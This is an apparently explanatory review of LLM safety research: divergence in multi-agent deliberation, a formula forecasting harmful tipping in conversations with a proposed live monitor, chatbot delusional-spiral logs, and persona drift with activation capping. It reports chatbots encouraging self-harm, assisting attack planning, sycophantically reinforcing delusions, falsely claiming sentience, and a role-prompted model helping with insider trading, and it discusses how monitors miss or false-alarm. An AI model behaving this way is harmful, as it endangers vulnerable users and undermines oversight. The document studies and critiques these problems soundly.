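$$D(t) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left\lVert \bar{p}_t^{(i)} - \bar{p}_t^{(j)} \right\rVert$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs, and $\bar{p}_t^{(i)}$ is the committee's average preference in round $t$ of run $i$. If one run has an average of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another has (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the distance between them is 0.14. The divergence index, $\lambda$, is the slope of $\log D(t)$ from round 3 to round 20. An index of 0.04 means the distance grows by about 4% per round and roughly doubles over those rounds. The index measures how fast runs separate, so two sets of runs can have the same index even if the runs in one set are much further apart.

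The researchers first sent identical prompts to commercial models at temperature zero, usually 20 times per setting. On a question about immigration rules, a committee of five GPT-4.1 mini agents with assigned roles departed from its most common decision in 45% of runs at temperature zero and 40% at 0.7, so lowering the temperature did not make the committee more consistent. Without assigned roles, the committee reached the same decision in every run at temperature zero.

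These results could be due only to rounding differences in a live service. The researchers therefore repeated the study on their own computer with fully deterministic software, and exact reruns gave identical results. They then gave each committee 20 versions of the same question: the original, ten rephrased by an AI model, and nine with only formatting changes. They checked by hand that the versions kept the same numbers, options and constraints.

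The committees still diverged over the rounds on nearly all the questions, and different versions often led to different final decisions. When the agents judged the question once, without discussion, their decisions often varied less between versions, though not in every setting. Discussion therefore seems to amplify the individual models' existing sensitivity to wording.

#### Roles, model mix and memory

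In the tests on commercial models, the committee's make-up affected how fast runs separated. The table gives the results for the health question. The last column is calculated from the index.

| Committee | Divergence index $\lambda$ | Growth in distance, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
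| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

On the health question, adding roles and mixing models each increased divergence, but the committee with both was about as unstable as the one with roles alone. The effect of roles is less general than this result suggests, because one-model committees had a higher index with roles than without them on only six of the 12 questions.

One of the committee's five roles was a chair, who was to guide the group towards consensus. The other four were to argue for welfare, rights, equity and security. On the immigration question, the chair changed its preferred option an average of 2.8 times per run, while every other role averaged less than one change. Removing the chair's instructions lowered the index from 0.0838 to 0.0304, and all 20 runs then reached the same decision, but the median time to reach a majority rose from 2 rounds to 16. Removing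 the instructions had a weaker effect on the other questions tested.

Shortening the agents' memory of earlier arguments also helped. Cutting its depth from 15 to 3 lowered the index on all four questions tested, and cutting it to 1 lowered the index on the two questions where this was tried. This suggests that small differences grow partly because agents keep responding to arguments from earlier rounds. Some runs still diverged with the shorter memory, and the study did not measure its effect on the quality of the decisions.

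The options were about equally attractive, so a changed decision could still be acceptable. Decisions might change less often on questions with one clearly better option. Shimao and colleagues do not claim that all committees are unstable or that their results prove chaos in the mathematical sense.

One of their supporting tests is weak. They sent each of six phrasings of the immigration question to the commercial service once, and four led to option A and two to option B. They take this as evidence that wording matters, but repeating one phrasing on that service already produced different decisions, so the deterministic experiment is much better evidence.

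### Repeatable answers can still be fragile or wrong

Two of the committee researchers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), later examined how a small disturbance spreads through an otherwise perfectly repeatable discussion in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They ran the health question on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, with greedy decoding and confirmed that they could replay the discussion exactly. They then altered the model's internal state at a single token and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

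Disturbing the internal state changed the text in 11.8% of 5,120 trials where the top two tokens had close scores, and in none of 2,560 trials where the top token was well ahead. Some disturbances were as large as the internal state, but with the two largest sizes excluded, the text still changed in 3.7% of the close-score trials and in none of the others.

The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. All 15 led to further differences in wording, and three led to a different final decision. These cases were selected, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often an altered token changes a decision in use. The disturbances were also artificial and did not imitate the rounding differences of a real server. The experiment shows that one altered token can change the outcome of a discussion that is otherwise exactly repeatable.

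Deterministic serving therefore guarantees only that the same input will give the same output on the same configuration. A slightly different input may still give a very different output, and Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their formal definition of determinism and still produce incorrect results.

A test that only repeats the same prompt on such a server will show a flip rate of zero, no matter how sensitive the model is to wording. To find the instability, testers would have to reword the prompt, reorder its parts or change its formatting.

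Determinism makes tests that compare two versions of a prompt more informative. If exact repeats always agree, any difference between the two versions' answers must come from the change the tester made. Determinism also helps after a failure, because investigators who have the original input and configuration can reproduce the faulty output.

### Replaying the same inputs on different hardware

Batch-invariant kernels give repeatable results on one type of chip with one version of the software, but a different GPU may still round differently. Allied military forces may install the same AI agent on different computers and assume that it will act the same way on all of them. *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes that NATO and AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United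 States, test this assumption in their existing trials.

Testers would first record the full configuration of each system, including its numerical precision, drivers and fallback rules. They would then replay the same mission inputs on each system while varying the load, power limits, processor speed and response time of the agent's tools. They would change these conditions one at a time to identify causes, and then together.

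To pass, the systems would have to stay within certain limits on every machine, though their text could differ. For example, an agent must never gain a permission because a safety check timed out. Testers would count prohibited actions, missed checks, and cases where an agent stopped without good reason.

An experiment on two similar Nvidia GPUs supports the decision not to require identical text. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran one small model on both, with the same batch-invariant server and the same requests. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls in the main tests, and a test for identical text would have flagged all of those calls. Yet accuracy differed by at most one percentage point in any configuration, and all nine conclusions the researchers rechecked stayed the same. Because similar accuracy can still hide flips in individual decisions, it is better to check specific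 limits case by case, as the article proposes.

Recording the software is at least as important as recording the chip. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models at temperature zero with six serving programs on one type of GPU. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 73.3% to 84.8%, and that of a small DeepSeek model from 61.7% to 78.9%. One program, Ollama, had the lowest score for both models, and without it the gaps shrink to 1.1 and 5.6 points. An outlier that large probably reflects different settings or a different version of the model file, not just rounding. Testers who didn't know which program each ally used might blame the hardware.

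The article's main example involves timing, not rounding. Two unmanned systems must each wait for a verification result before recommending the release of sensor data. One receives the result in time. The other is busier, reaches its deadline without it and follows its fallback rule. ReproFuse, the method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, makes the main calculations agree bit for bit across different GPU designs, but it would not prevent this difference because a slow computer would still miss its deadline. The safeguard is the fallback rule, which restricts the agent whenever a check is missing, and the proposed test would show whether that rule works under load.

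The proposal would need some additions to give reliable results. Testers should first run the same inputs several times on each system under unchanged conditions, because ordinary flips between runs could otherwise be mistaken for differences between machines. They would also need many replays to rule out rare prohibited actions. Once an agent takes a different action, the recorded inputs may no longer fit the situation, so tests of long missions would need a simulator that responds to the agent's actions.

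Machines could agree on a decision that is wrong. Eurasia Review cites a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if failures were independent. Copies of one AI model are much more alike than those programs were, so testers need a separate standard for the correct action.

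The article presents the danger as a possibility and reports no such failure in any exercise. Nobody appears to have tried the full test on military systems. A company could run a smaller version before moving a system to new GPUs or another cloud provider, by replaying logged requests on the old and new setups and comparing the decisions.

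## Forecasting when a conversation will turn harmful

A chatbot can answer well for many turns and then give harmful advice. This can happen even with greedy decoding on a single machine, where neither random sampling nor other users' requests affect the output. If the same text always leads to the same harmful answer, that answer should in principle be predictable.

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula for predicting when a conversation with an AI will turn harmful. They introduced it in April 2025 in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* and made their broadest claims for it in May 2026 in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. "Fusion-fission" refers to how animal groups merge and split, which Johnson and Huo compare to how words cluster and separate inside a model. They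 report that the formula classified about 90% of test cases correctly and could give a live warning. The formula is simple enough to work through by hand, but the tests fall far short of showing that its warnings would be reliable.

### Attention and internal vectors

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In Pythia-12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, each vector has 5,120 numbers. The model's 36 layers update the vectors in turn. The last token's vector after the final layer determines the scores for the next token.

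Attention is the part of each layer that carries information to a token from the tokens before it. It relies on the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. A dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions.

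In a simplified version of attention, the model takes the dot product of the current token's vector with the vector of each token so far. It converts the results into weights with the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities at a temperature of 1. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. The model then uses the weights to average the tokens' vectors. Real models first transform the vectors with matrices learned in training. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) leaves these matrices out of its arithmetic but notes that the sudden turn also occurs with them.

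Johnson and Huo apply this to phrases with similar meanings instead of single words. For the question "Is the Earth flat?", "The Earth is round" is a desirable phrase and "The Earth is flat" is an undesirable one. They run six phrases of each kind through the model and average the vectors at the second-to-last layer to get $B$ for desirable content and $D$ for undesirable content. $C$ is the average vector of the conversation so far.

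### The formula

The theory compares how well the conversation matches each kind of content. If $C \cdot D$ is larger than $C \cdot B$, the next content should be undesirable. The condition for an immediate turn is therefore

$$C \cdot (D - B) > 0$$

If the value is below zero, the model starts with desirable content. Each desirable sentence then becomes part of the text the model reads, and moves its internal state towards $B$. One might expect this to keep the conversation safe. But if $B \cdot D$ is larger than $B \cdot B$, desirable content matches $D$ even better than it matches $B$, and every good sentence brings the bad turn closer. The number of desirable sentences before the turn is approximately

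$$n^* = \frac{C \cdot (D - B)}{B \cdot (B - D)} \, e^{B \cdot (C - B)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. The fraction divides the conversation's initial lean towards $B$ by the amount each new sentence shifts it towards $D$. The exponential accounts for how much attention the new sentences pay to the original conversation compared with one another. If $B \cdot D$ is smaller than $B \cdot B$, a conversation that starts with desirable content never turns.

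$B \cdot D$ can exceed $B \cdot B$ only if $D$ is longer than $B$. A forecast of a delayed turn therefore depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions.

Suppose $B$ = (1, 0), $D$ = (1.2, 0.5) and $C$ = (1, −2). Then $D - B$ is (0.2, 0.5), and $C \cdot (D - B)$ is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the model starts with desirable content. $B \cdot (B - D)$ is −0.2. $B \cdot (C - B)$ is 0, which makes the exponential 1. The result is

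$$n^* = \frac{-0.8}{-0.2} \times 1 = 4$$

With the exponential equal to 1, the balance starts at −0.8 and each desirable sentence adds 0.2. After four sentences it reaches zero, and the output turns. The table shows the effect of changing the conversation or the undesirable content while $B$ stays at (1, 0).

| $C$ | $D$ | $C \cdot (D - B)$ | $B \cdot (D - B)$ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | (1.2, 0.5) | −0.8 | 0.2 | Turn after 4 sentences |
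| (1, −1) | (1.2, 0.5) | −0.3 | 0.2 | Turn after 2 sentences ($n^*$ = 1.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.2 | Immediate turn |
| (1, −2) | (0.8, 0.5) | −1.2 | −0.2 | No turn |

In the last row, each desirable sentence moves the balance further below zero.

Johnson and Huo's *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (February 2026) gives a version that adds up the contributions of all the earlier messages. If the conversation in the first row also contained an earlier message with the vector (1, 1), which leans towards $D$, the turn would come after one sentence instead of four. Messages that lean the other way delay the turn. In their first paper, Johnson and Huo used similar reasoning to argue that saying "please" to a chatbot makes almost no difference, because polite words overlap little with either kind of content.

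*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, July 2026) extended the theory to models with many layers. In its model, the turn comes when the original prompt's share of the internal state falls to a critical level. That level is 20% in the worked example, and a single layer reaches it when the prompt is one of five equally weighted items. Each extra layer puts some of the prompt back into the later positions, so its share falls more slowly and the turn comes later. In one simplified version, the delay stops growing after about five layers.

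### Tests on open models

The main test used seven open models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters: two versions of GPT-2, three of Pythia and two of Meta's OPT. They are small and old by current standards, and none had the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Johnson and Huo asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous, and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 19 of the 21 cases, the formula correctly forecast whether undesirable content would come immediately or after a delay.

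The test measured only the timing class, so a forecast of four sentences counted as correct if the turn came after ten. The 90% score is also less impressive when compared with a simple guess. In the February round, with six of the seven models, Johnson and Huo got 16 of 18 cases right, but always guessing "immediate" would have got 13. A method with that 72% accuracy would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time by luck. In May they compared the result only with a coin toss, which makes it look much more significant.

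The 21 cases are not independent either, because they repeat three questions across related models. Huo and Johnson acknowledge the uneven classes and this dependence in their July paper, which repeats the 19 out of 21 figure.

A more serious weakness is how the test decides that a turn has occurred. The February paper defines a turn as the first step where the growing text's dot product with $D$ is at least as large as its dot product with $B$. The forecast is the same comparison, made after one generated token. For immediate turns, the forecast and the outcome are therefore almost the same calculation, so their agreement is poor evidence that the text became harmful.

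The researchers also checked the text itself by having Claude label 704 sentences from the six smaller models, and manual labels matched all of them. The "undesirable" label covered off-topic and degenerate sentences as well as wrong or harmful ones. The labels matched the vector-based result in 16 of 18 cases. In the other two, the vectors indicated undesirable content but every sentence was acceptable.

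In the February chart, these two appear to be the only cases without an undesirable sentence. If so, an alarm that always went off would also have matched the labels in 16 of 18 cases. The test can show that the method misses few bad outputs, but it includes almost no safe outputs for measuring false alarms.

#### Negation and the choice of phrases

Both mismatches involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so the averages of their word vectors are close even though the sentences have opposite meanings. This is a known weakness of defining $B$ and $D$ by example phrases.

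The forecasts can also depend on which phrases the researchers choose. When Johnson and Huo resampled their six phrases 200 times, the confidence interval for $C \cdot (D - B)$ included zero for many combinations of model and question, so a different selection could have changed the sign and therefore the forecast. Johnson and Huo report that larger sets of phrases gave stable averages, and they rely mainly on the sign being the same in all six models for the flat-Earth and vaccine questions.

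For real applications, Johnson and Huo suggest building $B$ from approved material, such as clinical guidelines, and $D$ from records of past failures, such as documented misdiagnoses. This would make the choice of $B$ and $D$ less arbitrary, but it would be harder to do for harms that depend on who is asking. Advice about rifles is ordinary for a hunter but dangerous for a user who has just named a target, and a list of phrases captures the subject of a reply more easily than the user's intent.

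#### Inside the models

In Pythia-12B, the researchers tracked $C \cdot (D - B)$ from layer to layer as the model processed the flat-Earth question. It was slightly negative in the first layers, then turned positive and grew to 405 times its early size. For a question about the capital of France, it grew only 25-fold. They conclude that the model builds its preference for undesirable content as it processes the text. Vectors can also get longer across layers, which increases their dot products, so the difference between the two questions matters more than the 405-fold growth.

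Johnson and Huo also tested whether the parts of a model that the formula leaves out would prevent the turn. They built one complete layer with 50 different sets of random weights and gave it a tiny artificial vocabulary. All 50 versions turned within 12 steps, 40 of them at step five, one step later than attention alone. However, a single layer with random weights is very different from a trained model.

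The researchers used the largest model in the paper, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, only in a test of temperature. They grouped its sentences by similar spelling and looked at how the pattern of repetition changed as the temperature rose. This test did not use $B$ or $D$, so it does not show that the formula can forecast a harmful turn in a model of that size.

### Evidence from commercial chatbots

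Companies keep the internal vectors of their chatbots private, so Johnson and Huo could not apply the formula to them directly. They instead used two studies by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm.

For *Fake Friend* (2025), CCDH sent ChatGPT each of 60 high-risk prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse 20 times. It found harmful content in 53% of the 1,200 responses. For *Killer Apps* (2026), CCDH tested ten chatbots in conversations that escalated towards planning an attack. Eight assisted in more than half of their responses, and the rates across all ten ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity.

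Johnson and Huo relate these results to their formula. They attribute the differences in harm rates between topics to different values of $C \cdot (D - B)$. Some prompts drew both harmful and harmless responses when CCDH repeated them, which would fit a value near zero. Harm also became more severe as conversations went on, as it would if harmful content made further harmful content more likely.

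These matches are loose. Uneven safety training would also produce rates that differ by topic, and ordinary random sampling would produce mixed responses to a repeated prompt. Johnson and Huo say the full *Fake Friend* transcripts are not public, so they compared general patterns instead of calculating a forecast for each conversation.

They calculated $C \cdot (D - B)$ for eight prompts from the study's case studies and got the expected sign every time. But the vectors came from Pythia-12B, not ChatGPT. A fair test would also include harmless prompts on the same topics, because a method that flags every mention of an eating disorder would also pass the current test.

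### The Stanford conversations

The largest dataset in the May paper comes from people who said that chatbots had harmed them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led team (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 users. Some users answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

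The researchers defined 28 types of message and had a Gemini model label every message. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. It responded inconsistently in crises. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in a third, although the paper elsewhere gives the latter figure as 17%.

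Johnson and Huo used the labels to classify messages as undesirable or not. They ran a regression on 207,443 chatbot replies in 3,278 conversations to estimate how three features of a conversation relate to the odds that the next reply is undesirable.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of undesirable content so far | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| Undesirable user message just before | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
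| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. An odds ratio of 4.73 would raise a 10% chance of an undesirable reply to 34%, while 1.04 would leave it almost unchanged. Johnson and Huo argue that only a theory like theirs explains why earlier content has the strongest relationship, the latest user message the second strongest and length the weakest.

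#### What the regression can show

Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the regression tests a consequence of the theory, that harmful content tends to lead to more harmful content. It does not test the formula itself, because it uses labels for what each message contained and no internal vectors.

Part of the relationship may come from differences between conversations. Suppose a chatbot gives undesirable replies at a constant rate of 5% in conversations about work and 50% in romantic role-play. The share of undesirable content so far would still predict the next reply, because it indicates which kind of conversation this is, even though neither kind gets worse as it goes on.

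Johnson and Huo also tested whether differences between conversations could explain the persistence. They shuffled the labels within each conversation, which keeps its overall share of undesirable content the same. Neighbouring chatbot replies were more alike in the real order than in any of 100 shuffles, so differences between conversations cannot explain all of the persistence. However, the correlation was small, at 0.09 compared with an average of −0.07 after shuffling, and a change of topic halfway through a conversation could also produce it.

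The result for length does not show that long conversations are safe. A longer conversation gives undesirable content more chances to enter, but the regression counts that content separately, so any risk that length adds in this way would appear in the first row of the table, not the third. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient than after other messages. They suggest that safeguards may weaken over many turns.

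The argument from the ordering of the odds ratios is also weak. An odds ratio depends on the unit of measurement, and a change in the share of earlier content is hard to compare with the presence of one message. Johnson and Huo say that if conversations stayed on one topic, the first two odds ratios would be about equal. But the whole history is usually a better guide to the topic than a single message, so staying on one topic could produce the same ordering.

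The labels contain many errors. Moore and colleagues checked 280 randomly chosen message labels. Gemini had marked 49 as matches, and most human raters disagreed with 30 of those. Gemini also received the three messages preceding each one, so one misreading could affect several neighbouring labels and make the persistence look stronger than it is. The researchers recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to filter messages before people review them.

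Two of the 19 users supplied 48% of the messages. Johnson and Huo's analysis allows for similarity between messages from the same person, but such corrections are unreliable with so few people. The reported p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²³ is therefore too precise to take literally. The study also had no comparison users without delusions, so the data cannot show whether the same pattern appears in healthy conversations.

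Johnson and Huo also present the result as a prediction made eleven months before the data appeared. Their April 2025 preprint implies that undesirable content in a prompt makes the turn happen sooner. But its main text is about a turn within one response, and does not include the predictions about user messages, persistence and conversation length that they later tested.

#### Other explanations for the spirals

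The Stanford group's own model of how the delusions grew, presented in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), estimates how strongly users and chatbots influenced themselves and each other. Users had a strong but short-lived effect on the chatbot, and the chatbot had a longer-lasting effect on them. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This fits Johnson and Huo's finding that undesirable replies persist, but it does not depend on any assumption about vectors inside the chatbot.

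*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational person talking to a chatbot that favours whatever the person already believes. The person can become confident in a false belief even when the chatbot states only true facts, because it selects the facts that support that belief. The chatbot might behave the same way throughout while the person's beliefs change, so an alarm triggered only when its replies turn from good to bad could miss the harm.

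These explanations can all be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. If harmful content in the conversation leads to more of it, starting a new chat should help. If constant agreement is the cause, the chatbot would need to challenge the user or present evidence against the user's belief.

### The proposed live warning

Johnson and Huo want developers to run the formula alongside the model as it writes. A developer would calculate $B$ and $D$ once for each subject. The software would compare the conversation with both vectors, update the forecast after each turn, and raise an alarm when $n^*$ falls below a chosen limit. This needs only a few dot products per token, which is very little computation compared with running the model.

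The monitor needs access to the model's internal vectors, which the developer of a commercial chatbot could provide but its customers could not. For open models, the monitor could run on the user's device. The February paper proposes it mainly for phones that run a model offline, where a company's filters can't be applied. The monitor would check only for the kinds of content that $B$ and $D$ describe, so it might miss a broader drift in the model's character.

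Little is known about how often the method would raise false alarms. The May paper reports 100% sensitivity in the sentence check, meaning the method missed no undesirable outputs, but its main text gives no false-alarm rate. The two known errors were both false alarms, but the test included too few safe outputs to give a useful estimate of the rate in real conversations.

The errors with negation are a particular concern because good safety responses often use negation. A chatbot that tells a user not to stop taking a medicine, or that denies being conscious, uses many of the same words as the harmful reply. An alarm that confuses the two might interrupt the chatbot while it is correcting a dangerous belief.

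Even a low false-alarm rate could cause problems at scale. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 replies are harmful, and the monitor catches all of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It would raise 5,095 alarms, about 2% of them correct. Human reviewers could not realistically check alarms at that rate for a popular chatbot. If the system blocked flagged replies automatically, it would block about 50 safe replies for every harmful one.

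The formula would be most useful for delayed turns, but only five of the 18 turns the small models produced in the February test were delayed. The other 13 were immediate, which left no desirable sentences in which to intervene. The system could still block the reply before the user sees it, but so could an ordinary filter that reads the finished text.

A convincing test would use a current chat model and fix the phrases for $B$ and $D$ in advance. It would include many harmless conversations, especially ones in which the chatbot refuses a request or corrects the user. It should report how often the method misses a harmful turn, how often it raises a false alarm and how early it warns, and compare these results with those of a text filter. Comparing them with the simple rule that the next reply will resemble the last one would also be useful, since undesirable replies tend to cluster.

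*DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to test how chatbots respond in long conversations, and finds that current models still show the behaviours associated with such spirals. Developers could start by running the formula on these transcripts, although they would have to add harmless conversations to measure false alarms.

It would help if a separate group ran the test, because Johnson is a co-founder of a company that advises on AI deployment. The February paper discloses this interest and describes it as not directly related to the work. Huo and Johnson point to independent physics research by Bhattacharjee and Lee, who studied a related description of attention in GPT-2, but results from GPT-2 cannot establish that the formula gives useful warnings in a modern chatbot.

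A developer would also need to decide what the system does after an alarm. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) describes two interventions tested on GPT-2. One widens the gap between the two leading options when they come too close, and the other adjusts the temperature to balance the risk of a bad turn against too much randomness. The paper reports that both improved performance on a simple benchmark. Widening the gap would make the leading option harder to displace, which would help only if that option was the desirable one.

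## Drift away from the assistant character in long conversations

Johnson and Huo's formula can warn only of harmful content that a developer has described in advance. A more general way to monitor a long conversation is to measure which character the model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal vectors of three open models that separates the helpful assistant from other characters. Emotional and philosophical conversations moved the models away from the assistant. Limiting that movement cut harmful replies to one type of attack by nearly 60%.

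A language model first learns to predict text of all kinds, so it can write in the voice of almost any character. Developers then train it to answer as one character: a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. Lu and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, studied how firmly this training ties a model to that character. They call movement away from the character "persona drift". Persona drift happens within a single conversation, unlike the drift of a whole system over months.

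### How the axis is computed

The three models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers drew up a list of 275 characters, such as editor and ghost, with five instructions for playing each one. Every model answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per character. Each model also answered the questions as itself, either with no instruction or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

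A judge model then sorted the responses by how fully the model had taken on the role. For each character, the researchers averaged the vectors of all the response tokens at a given layer. The assistant axis is the difference between two averages:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The first is the model's average vector when it answers as itself, and the second is its average vector over all the characters it played fully. Dividing $a$ by its length gives a direction $v$ of length 1. The model's position along the axis is the dot product $h \cdot v$, where $h$ is its current internal vector. A higher value means the model is closer to the assistant character.

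Any two groups of responses will differ in this way, so the researchers checked whether this difference reflects something important in the models. They looked for the direction along which the 275 characters differ most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or artistic characters, such as the bard, to professional ones, such as the reviewer, with the assistant near the professional end. This direction was similar to the assistant axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 (1 would mean identical directions) at the middle layer.

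Moving a model along the axis also changed its behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After they pushed its vectors away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

Other directions would probably work besides this axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only for measurement. Its experiments suggest that models use some of the same mechanisms to distinguish the assistant from a role-play character as they do to distinguish it from a story. A low position on such an axis may therefore mean only that the model is writing fiction.

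### Which conversations moved the models

To follow the models over many turns, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, which were coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI. At each turn, the researchers averaged the vectors of the response tokens and calculated the average's position along the axis.

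Coding conversations kept all three models close to the assistant character. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved every model away, whichever model played the user. Llama moved furthest in discussions of whether AI has subjective experience.

The researchers also grouped individual user messages by their effect. Clearly limited tasks, technical questions, editing and practical how-to questions kept the models close to the assistant character. The models moved away from it when users pressed them to reflect on themselves, demanded that they describe their own experience, asked for a specific authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress.

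The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, but their regression did not include the previous position, so it did not compare the two directly. Johnson and Huo's regression pointed to the earlier conversation instead, but the two studies measured different things, and a user's latest message usually depends on what came before.

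In one case study, Qwen moved away from the assistant character and then back towards it. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position dropped. Qwen then answered several requests for unethical information. After the user asked some ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the assistant's normal range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, so the return had restored some of its caution but left its decision unstable.

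#### Much longer coding sessions

Fifteen turns is a short session for a coding agent. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real agent sessions, mostly software work, with up to 2,484 user turns. They copied a session at different points and asked the copy a question, such as what its favourite programming language was, leaving the original undisturbed. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python after a long session.

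A judge model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The researchers tested 23 models after the same long session and after meaningless text of equal length. For 17 of them, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. The drop often appeared at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be agent work in general rather than the events of one session.

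Choosing Python is harmless, and Ding and colleagues measured the style of the answers, not the models' internal vectors, so their results don't contradict the finding that short coding chats keep a model near the assistant character. However, after a real session, some models were also worse at following an instruction to output one command and nothing else.

### Position and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant makes harmful replies more likely. They had each model answer ten harmless questions in each of the 275 roles, one per conversation, and recorded its position each time. They then continued each of these 2,750 conversations with 440 different harmful questions.

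The correlation between the first position and the rate of harmful replies had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the assistant very rarely gave harmful replies, but many distant characters were harmless too. The demon was more harmful than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

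An alarm based only on position would therefore go off in many harmless conversations. Tracking individual traits, such as sycophancy, could make it more specific. Earlier work by Anthropic measures directions for these traits and proposes tracking them during a conversation so that developers or users can step in. Tracking them during training might also reveal a change like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update. The alarm could require both that the model has moved away from the assistant character and that a harmful trait has become stronger, but this combination would need testing.

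The test also relied on explicit instructions to play a role, so it does not show how often a model becomes harmful after drifting from the assistant character in an ordinary conversation. The evidence that this happens comes from a few case studies, which the researchers created to look for such failures.

### How activation capping works

"Activations" is another name for a model's internal vectors. Activation capping limits how far they can move from the assistant. For each token at a chosen layer, the software:

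1. calculates the position $h \cdot v$;
2. leaves the vector alone if the position is at or above a threshold $\tau$;
3. otherwise adds just enough of $v$ to bring the position up to $\tau$.

The formula for all three steps is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), the threshold is 5, and a token's vector is (2, 1). Its position is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is 3 below the threshold. The software adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which gives (3.8, 3.4). The new position is 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5. A vector of (6, 5) has a position of 7.6, which is above the threshold, so the software doesn't change it.

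Despite its name, the cap is a lower limit, so it doesn't stop the position from going higher. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this kind of limit a floor. The table compares the cap with activation addition, an older method that moves every token by the same amount.

| Position before | After capping at 5 | After adding 3 |
|---|---|---|
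| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 7.6 | 7.6 | 10.6 |

Both methods correct the first token, but addition also moves the third, which needed no correction.

To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues calculated positions for 912,000 responses, some from the assistant and some from other characters. A threshold at the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the average assistant response also lies at about that point. If so, roughly half of ordinary assistant responses would have an average position below the threshold, and capping would slightly alter them. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched.

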